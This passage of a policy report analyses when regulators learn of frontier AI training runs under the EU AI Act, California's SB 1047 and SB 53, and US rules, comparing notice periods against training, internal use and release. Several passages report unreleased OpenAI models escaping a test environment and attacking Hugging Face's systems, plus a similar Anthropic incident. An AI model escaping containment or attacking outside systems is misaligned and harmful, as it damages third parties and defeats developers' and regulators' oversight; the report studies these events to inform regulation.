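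A developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could train a series of small models, extrapolate from them as Meta did for its science-question test, and show that the expected scores fall well short of those of today's leading models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the planned compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument would be harder to make for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

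Forecasts of this kind predict scores on familiar tests better than they predict new dangers, which small models may not reveal. A developer could forecast a mediocre score on general knowledge in good faith and still be surprised by what the finished model can do with software vulnerabilities. The Commission partly allows for this by making exemptions conditional. A provider must notify again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, and the Commission can then reverse the decision. But this depends on the provider testing for unexpected capabilities and reporting them.

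The European Commission does not accept planned safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, as grounds for an exemption. It reasons that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can later use the same safeguards to help meet that obligation. The Commission's position seems right, especially for a model that has not been trained, because nobody can test its safeguards yet. Someone who stole the weights might also be able to remove the safeguards.

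Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's obligations. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the provider's extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, so a developer that starts training soon after its notice has to plan as though the Commission will reject its arguments.

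The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a procedure called designation. It can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, such as a distilled one, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Designation gives little early warning, because officials need evidence of what the model can do or how widely people use it, and the provider's extra duties begin only once the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate that model too, and the duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition.

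### Models that stay in-house

A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read literally, these definitions would rule out any duty to notify before training, since no model is on the market at that point.

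The European Commission avoids this result by looking at the company's intention. When the duty took effect in August 2025, the Commission expected notices within two weeks from companies that had trained, were training or were planning to train such a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". A company that trains a model purely for itself has no such intention. But internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the company needs the model for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others, or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in France would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that only helps its developer with research, or a parent model that exists to train a commercial student model.

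A company could also train a model for internal research, later decide to sell it in Europe, and argue that its duty to notify began with that decision. Or a developer could clearly exclude the EU market from the outset, but another company could build the model into a product and sell it in the EU. That second company then becomes the provider and must notify the Commission. In both cases, the Commission would learn of the model only after it had been trained.

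In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar incident involving Anthropic followed. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported a dispute over whether the AI Act applied. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It does not address a model that gets out of a supposedly closed test. The Commission told MLex that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

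Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that a case-by-case approach does not give legal certainty. In his view, the risk arises once the technology is available, whether or not the public can use it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk's reading might let the Commission act after an agent escapes, but it would not lead developers to notify the Commission before training, because no developer plans an escape. Lagodinsky's objection is a bigger problem for the notification duty, because early notice is most valuable when a model can do harm before release, yet the law is least certain to require it if no release is planned.

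According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. It is not public whether OpenAI had ever notified the Commission of the models involved. Even if it had, the Commission would have learned from the notice only that large models were coming, and nothing about how OpenAI tested them.

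### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could decide on exemptions and designations from August 2025, but its enforcement powers began a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluations can take place before a model's release. The Commission can also fine providers for breaches, including failure to notify, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than the $10,000 fine for ignoring the American survey.

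The European Commission appears to have the legal power to take a model off the market. It lists recall among the measures available under Article 93 of the Act, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier repeated in September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models and can only impose fines. Scannell's practical point is harder to answer than his legal one, since a recall achieves little if copies of the model remain on the internet. A recall also achieves little against a model that its developer has never released.

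The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. MLex reported that more than 30 companies received them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The Office therefore has some idea of who these providers are, though it is unclear from this whether it learned from notices or from the press. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

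Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither the list nor any individual notification appears to be public. As with the American survey, outsiders can't tell how many companies gave notice before training or how far in advance they did so. Some models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 may not yet comply fully, because their providers have until August 2, 2027 to do so.

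### Changing the threshold

Article 51 lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators through a delegated act. This is a type of regulation that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects, or sooner if both confirm that they will not object.

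Pressure to use this power began early. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

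Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Article 51 defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the European Commission confirms that this level is not fixed. Under that definition, the threshold should rise as leading developers use more compute. If the purpose is instead to cover every model capable of a particular harm, better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

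As long as the threshold stays at 10^25, the rules can adjust to advances in AI only through providers contesting their classification. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a provider just above the threshold has a better case for exemption each year. But each provider has to file its own evidence, and officials have to assess it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If they spend their time on models well behind the frontier, they have less for the planned training runs that most need attention.

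The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged and kept the Commission's power to change the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have since adopted a delegated act changing the threshold. Even if it adopted one in December 2026, the act would not normally take effect before March 2027, so a developer planning a run of just over 10^25 FLOP this winter should expect to notify the Commission.

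## What did California try to require before training, and what did it enact?

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take precautions before they started training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it applied to models based on their size. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but requires much less. A developer becomes subject to SB 53 when it starts a training run of that size, but it does not have to notify the state.

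### The first version of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 first tried to make developers judge a model's danger before training it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, describes the March 20 version of the bill. Under it, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain harms significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to allow for what outside experts might get the model to do with further training. It then had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury and send it, with reasons, to a new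 state office, the Frontier Model Division.

A developer that could not rule out such capabilities could still train the model, but first it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and give the Division a written safety plan. If there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model to cause one of these harms, the developer could not start training. This came close to requiring permission, but the developer itself would have decided whether it could go ahead.

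To make the determination, developers needed knowledge they did not have, since small trial runs may not reveal a dangerous ability. A developer that made a good-faith mistake would still have complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model. Even so, a cautious company training the largest model yet would probably have taken the precautions rather than certify anything.

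The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a marked-up text from April, replaces "require" with "authorize", so developers could choose to make the determination to avoid the other duties. In June, an Assembly committee proposed removing that option, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Under that proposal, every developer of a covered model, the bill's term for a model it regulated, would have had to take the precautions.

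The March version also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This could have covered a model trained with little compute by distilling a much larger one. But the comparison was hard to make in 2024 because developers had no scores from models above the threshold. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page promoting the bill, such models would be substantially more powerful than any that then existed.

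It was also unclear which year's models should set the standard. The definition still contained the words "in 2024", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as a drafting leftover that Wiener had agreed to delete. If the date had stayed, the clause would arguably have covered any later model as good as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little compute the later model used, whereas deleting the date would have let the standard rise as training methods improved.

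The final bill dropped the performance clause and added a cost test.

| | March 2024 | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million |
| Judgement of danger before training | Required, under penalty of perjury | Not required |
| Precautions before training | Required if the developer could not rule out hazardous capabilities | Required for every covered model |
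| Effect of an unreasonable risk | No training | No release, and no use beyond training and evaluation |
| Sent to the state before training | The determination or the safety plan | A redacted safety plan |

### The cost test and the power to change the threshold

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have had developers use average cloud prices at the start of training to calculate whether a run passed the $100 million threshold. At the price and efficiency that Heim and Koessler assume, a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, so the bill would have covered only runs above about 1.4 × 10^26. At the 40% utilisation in the Llama example, a 10^26 run costs about $126 million, so the bill would have covered it. The text let developers reasonably assess the cost themselves and did not specify a utilisation, so a company near the threshold would have had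 some room to choose its estimate.

The cost test was meant to reassure small companies. Wiener argued that the bill's limits would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The Assembly committee made the same argument in June and stressed that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

From 2027, a state agency would have had to update the 10^26 figure every year by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed likely to cause serious harm, as well as federal thresholds and the views of industry, academics and others. If the agency had adopted no regulation, 10^26 would have stayed in force.

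The agency could have raised the compute threshold, but lowering it would have achieved little, because smaller runs would still have cost less than the law's $100 million minimum. If better algorithms had made runs of 10^25 operations dangerous, the agency could not have brought them under the law.

Falling prices would have made this worse, because the bill adjusted the $100 million for consumer inflation but not for cheaper computation. If the price of computation kept halving every two years, the smallest run costing $100 million would have grown from 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 to nearly 3 × 10^26 in 2026.

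The bill set a separate threshold for companies that fine-tuned a covered model. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third rule. But the California threshold did not grow with the original model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it would have been only 3% of the original compute, so the bill would have covered modifications about a tenth the size of the smallest ones the EU rule covers.

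The original developer was meant to remain responsible for copies fine-tuned below that threshold. But read literally, the final text covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. This was presumably a drafting mistake, and it would have left out the cheapest and probably most common kind of fine-tuning.

### What a developer would have had to do before training

The final bill listed the precautions that a developer had to take "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The main ones were:

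- **Cybersecurity.** The developer had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services.
- **Full shutdown.** It had to be able to stop the training run promptly, along with the model and every modified copy under its control. It also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.
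- **A written safety plan.** The plan had to describe the developer's protections, its tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

The developer also had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the plan and review it every year.

A company can meet these duties without knowing what the model will be able to do, so they suit an early trigger better than the safety determination did. Writing the plan in advance also makes it harder for a company to choose lenient tests after seeing the results, although the bill let the company change its plan if it published the new version within 30 days. The shutdown duty would have been most effective during training. It did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded, as the Assembly committee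 pointed out to worried open-source developers.

The final bill would have required the developer to publish a redacted version of the plan before training and send it to California's Attorney General, who could ask for the full text. Under the June version, the developer would have sent the plan to the Frontier Model Division, a specialist office, as soon as it created the plan. Neither version required the plan to state the size, date or location of the run. The final bill also set no minimum time between filing the plan and starting the run, so a company could have filed it the day before. A company that had already filed a plan could perhaps have reused it for its next model, and the state would then have received nothing new.

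Cloud companies could have filled part of this gap. Anyone operating a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in the federal order, would have had to ask customers who rented enough computing power whether they intended to train a covered model. But the operator would only have had to keep the answers for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request, so officials would have needed to suspect something before they asked.

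The state would have learned about the model's actual risks only later, from the developer's first statement of compliance. That statement would have had to include the developer's assessment of the harm the model could cause, and it was due within 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. Independent audits would have been annual, starting in 2026.

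The penalty for a first violation could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the smallest covered run, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied only if the violation caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had simply started training without a plan, the Attorney General could have sought a court order but probably not a penalty.

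### Newsom's veto

On September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, rejecting its use of cost and computation to decide which models to regulate (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). Newsom wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The governor also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

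Wiener replied that the dangers were not speculative. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill covered, and that large models could make it easier to shut down a power grid or build a chemical weapon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered the argument about settings more directly in *newsom vetoes sb 1047*. Mowshowitz saw a choice between making developers build powerful systems safely and restricting what people may do with unsafe ones, and thought nobody could enforce such restrictions.

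Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous. The amendments had made the bill more vulnerable to this objection by removing the clause on similar performance, though even that clause would have missed most specialised models because it relied on common benchmarks. The objection is a good reason to add rules for small models, as the federal order did with its lower threshold for biological data, but a weak reason to leave large ones unregulated.

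Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which a model is used conflicts with the purpose of an early trigger. A general-purpose model has no setting before training, and the same model may later write recipes and search for software flaws. A rule based on use cannot apply until the model is usable, so it cannot require developers to protect the model during training. Newsom's objection would have been stronger against duties that applied to each use, but SB 1047 mostly regulated model development.

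### Who is covered by SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study the question. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and warned against relying on a single threshold. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of the advice on transparency but kept the 10^26 threshold. It became law on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. By itself, this definition would cover only models that had already passed the threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or "initiated the training" of such a model and who "has used, or intends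 to use" that much compute. A developer is therefore covered from the first day of a run if it intends the total to exceed 10^26. In the Llama example, coverage would begin about 183 days before Meta's machines reached the threshold.

SB 53 does not cover a developer that has booked chips for its first frontier model but has not started training, because the statute requires training to have begun. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before passage, describes the definition more broadly, as covering anyone who "plans to train" a frontier model. The difference matters mainly for newcomers, because a company that has already trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer while it plans the next.

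The words "has used, or intends to use" also seem to exempt companies that make small changes to someone else's model. A startup that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^23 of its own has not used enough compute to count as a frontier developer.

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 1047 would have based its duties on the cost of the model, regardless of the company's revenue. Under SB 53, a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers can train one of the world's largest models and avoid most of the law. It may also face little penalty for violating the duties that do apply to it, since the law's civil penalties cover only large frontier developers.

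### When the duties apply

| Stage | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nothing | Nothing for a particular run, but they must have a published safety framework |
| During training and internal use | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
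| At release | Publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses | Publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |

The framework is the closest equivalent to SB 1047's safety plan. It must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models against theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The state does not set standards for any of this, but a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An established company will already have a framework before its next training run. A newcomer with enough revenue needs one only once it starts training, so the law does not clearly require it to have security in place when training begins.

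While a model is in internal use, the company confidentially sends the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly committee considered them particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The summaries could give the state its first official information about an unreleased model. But the company may choose a different reasonable schedule, and the model is already in use by the time the state receives a summary.

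SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 on theft. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a covered model's weights within 72 hours, but SB 53 counts theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If spies copied a half-trained model, SB 53 would not require the company to report it until someone was hurt. By then it would be too late for the state to do much about the stolen copy.

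Employees may be a better source of early warning. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection applies during training as well as after release, but a warning still depends on an employee recognising the danger and being willing to report it.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of letting companies design their own safeguards, but it does not explain why the state should not be told about a planned training run. Requiring notice would also be a form of transparency and would not prescribe any safeguards.

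### What the legislature removed from SB 53

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. Lawmakers changed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries.

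The most important change for the threshold was that officials lost the power to revise it. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year, with its first report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and aim to let them tell earlier where possible. The federal order, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 all gave officials some power to change the compute figure. Under the enacted California law, it will stay at 10^26 until the legislature passes another law.

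SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's objection to judging models by size. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to legislate again. But SB 53 made a crude threshold easier to defend by reducing the consequences of misclassifying a model. If the 10^26 threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to publish some documents, whereas SB 1047 would have required precautions, audits and possibly a delay to release.

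New York and Illinois adopted the same 10^26 and $500 million figures in laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, and New York dropped an earlier test of $100 million in computing costs to do so, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Both states go beyond California by barring large developers from developing a frontier model there without a disclosure statement on file. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement has to identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its training runs. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, omits California's phrase about compute a developer "intends to use", which makes it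 less clear that the law covers an unfinished run.

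## How much warning do these rules give, and is it enough?

The warning ranges from several months to none. If a developer settles its plans six weeks before training, the EU's rule gives officials 30 days' notice before training starts and four and a half months' notice before the developer's own staff begin to use the model. The proposed American rule would have given notice either 45 days before training or 45 days after it started, depending on whether the developer settled its plans on January 15 or January 16. California's SB 53 requires no advance notice. Four and a half months is enough time to negotiate access and design tests, but officials can't run the tests until the model exists, and a month is too short to fix a badly secured data centre.

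### How long each stage takes

The first step towards a frontier model is building a data centre and filling it with chips, which can take more than a year. The site then serves many models, so an order for chips reveals little about any one of them. Companies rarely disclose when they decide how large a training run will be, so planning is the hardest stage to put a date on.

The best data are on pre-training. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time had grown about 1.4 times a year. This trend should end soon, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to wait and use newer ones. Epoch expects runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. Projecting its trend backwards gives a little under six months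 for a run in early 2026. Longer runs give governments more time after a notice, but that time will stop growing when runs stop getting longer.

Later stages can be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and press reports had suggested that pre-training ended shortly before March 24. If they were right, OpenAI needed little more than a month for post-training, testing and preparing the release. Some releases involve no new pre-training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* (2026) counts five other releases in the GPT-5 series in the preceding year. A rule based on planned runs would have given no new warning of models like these.

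Developers also use models themselves before releasing them. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview starting on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated April 7, 42 days later. Even then, Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of mostly American companies.

The last column of this table sets out an invented model, which makes it possible to compare the rules.

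| Stage | Recent evidence | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and site | Can take more than a year, and serves many models | Already in place |
| Planning | Companies rarely disclose it | Settled on January 16 |
| Pre-training | A little under six months on Epoch AI's trend | March 1 to June 1 |
| Post-training and first tests | About a month to release for GPT-5.5, if press reports were right | June 1 to June 15 |
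| Internal use | 42 days before limited release for Claude Mythos Preview | From June 15 |
| Release | Sometimes in steps, with selected companies first | September 1 |

### One model under every rule

Suppose the run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold discussed so far for general-purpose models. To finish in 92 days, the developer needs about 64,000 H100s at the 40% utilisation of the Llama example. The developer sells its models in Europe, has revenue of more than $500 million and files every document on the last permitted day. The table shows when officials would first hear from the developer, including under the two American proposals that never took effect. The last row shows when officials could first get access to the model under President Trump's voluntary order of June 2026.

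| Rule | First notice | Start of training, March 1 | Internal use, June 15 | Release, September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | January 30 | 30 days before | 136 days before | 214 days before |
| EU AI Act, if the developer makes its estimate on February 28 | March 14 | 13 days after | 93 days before | 171 days before |
| Proposed US rule | April 15 | 45 days after | 61 days before | 139 days before |
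| Proposed US rule, if the developer settles its plans on January 15 | January 15 | 45 days before | 151 days before | 229 days before |
| SB 1047 | February 28 | 1 day before | 107 days before | 185 days before |
| SB 53 | September 1 | 184 days after | 78 days after | Same day |
| US order of 2026 (access) | August 2 | 154 days after | 48 days after | 30 days before |

The rule in the Federal Register had four fixed filing dates a year, so a one-day difference in the plan moves the American notice by 90 days. Many developers would have missed a filing date by more than a day. If a company settled its plans at random times of year, always 44 days before training as in the example, it would have given notice before training only about half the time. The EU avoids this problem by counting its two weeks from when the developer knows the model will pass the threshold.

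The EU rule's weakness is that the developer has some control over that date, because the European Commission does not say how early the estimate must be made. A developer that waits until February 28 to make the estimate can file on March 14, though it might then have to explain why it did not foresee the result in January, when it settled the plan.

Without its planning clause, the AI Act's duty to notify would begin only when the running total passed 10^25 FLOP. The machines in the example would reach that point on March 5, so the notice would be due on March 19. The planning clause therefore adds 48 days of warning. It would add far more for a run only just above 10^25 FLOP, because the developer would not pass the threshold until training was almost over.

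The American rule has a separate duty to report large computing clusters, but 64,000 H100s would not have triggered it. At the speed used in the Llama example, their combined peak is about 6.3 × 10^19 operations a second, below the reporting threshold of 10^20.

The notice under SB 1047 would have been a safety plan that did not have to mention the training run. The date for SB 53 is when the developer's public report is due, at the model's release. *California SB 53* (2025) also requires confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but these could arrive even later. If the developer's three-month schedule started on June 15, its first summary would be due on September 15, two weeks after the public could use the model.

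### Internal use as the deadline

The last column of the table is the right measure of warning only if a model can do no harm before release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence that unreleased models can do harm. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", and argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Whether it does will matter more as companies use unreleased models to help develop new ones.

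Every lead time in the example is 78 days shorter if it is measured to the start of internal use instead of to release. The EU rule still gives more than four months, but the American rule gives only two. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have spent at least one of those months waiting for answers, because companies had 30 days to reply to its questions. If it sent the questions on the day it received the notice, it would have had the answers on May 15, a month before staff began using the model. The voluntary American order gives the least warning of the arrangements that give any before release. Even if the developer offered the full 30 days of access, officials would first see the model seven weeks after the developer's staff started using it.

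A June 15 deadline may also be too late, because developers test models before giving them to staff, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Thieves may be interested even earlier, perhaps when a model is only half trained. The example run reaches that point on April 16, 76 days after the EU notice but only one day after the American one.

OpenAI has since tightened its controls on moving a model from training to internal use. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and an alignment evaluation required before internal use. If other developers also required this evaluation, regulators would have a clearer date to work towards than they have now, when internal use can spread gradually from one team to the next.

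### What officials have to do in that time

After receiving a notice, a government has to get access to the model, prepare and run tests, and check the developer's security. It can start some of this work long before the model exists.

European officials recently took about two months to negotiate access to an AI model. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far-reaching hacking abilities, on April 7, 2026. By mid-May, the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access, without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. On June 1, 55 days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body to get it. About two weeks later, an American export-control order cut off Europe, including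 ENISA, from Anthropic's two most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

The Commission was negotiating without enforcement powers. Its spokesman promised that it would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information 22 days after gaining its powers. Those requests went to much of the industry at once, so they are a poor guide to how quickly the Office would act on one worrying notice. Even another 55-day negotiation would fit within the 136 days between the EU notice and internal use. But early notice would not protect the Commission from another decision in Washington.

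The American government has less need for early notice to arrange access to models. By May 2026, every major American developer had voluntarily agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test its models before release. The Center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The newest agreements also cover assessments after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A company can withdraw from its agreement, but while it stays in, officials do not have to negotiate access again for each model.

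Early notice helps most with designing tests. The June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). That deadline is a reasonable guess at how long a new set of tests takes to design, though it doesn't show how long the work actually took. In the example, officials who started on January 30 would finish on March 31, when training was a third complete. Under the American rule, they would finish on June 14, the day before internal use.

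Without that preparation, access to the finished model may be of little use. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release in February 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The blogger miclchen collected this case and others from public documents in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research, and a person spot-checked it.

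Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, 20 business days is the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Few testers in miclchen's collection had close to that long. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. The collection includes only disclosed durations, so other testers may have had more time.

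In the example, internal use begins two weeks after pre-training ends. This leaves ten business days for testing, half of what the code recommends, and giving notice in January does not lengthen that period. Testers could start on unfinished versions in April or May, but these may behave differently from the final one. To get 20 business days of testing on the finished model, a regulator would have to make the developer postpone internal use until about the end of June.

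The June 2026 order's 30 days of access would just cover the 20 business days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days, which would have been too short to cover them.

Developers can finish safeguards too late for outside testers to check them. Before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards against hacking misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Several months' notice of the training run would probably not have changed this, because the problem arose at the end of development.

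Security is the most urgent check because the model could be stolen before training ends. The EU's 30 days leave very little time for it. The notice does not have to describe the developer's security, so officials have to ask. If they asked on January 30 and allowed the 30 days that the American rule gave companies, the answers would arrive on March 1, the day training starts. That might be soon enough for officials to notice that a developer has no serious protection against foreign intelligence services, but not for the developer to rebuild its systems.

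Under the American rule, the Bureau would have asked better questions, but as the law firm Steptoe (2024) pointed out, it would have had power only to collect information, not to make a company change anything. Steptoe thought that companies might still review their practices once they knew questions were coming. This is plausible, even if the Bureau were slow to respond, because a company would begin its review as soon as it planned the run.

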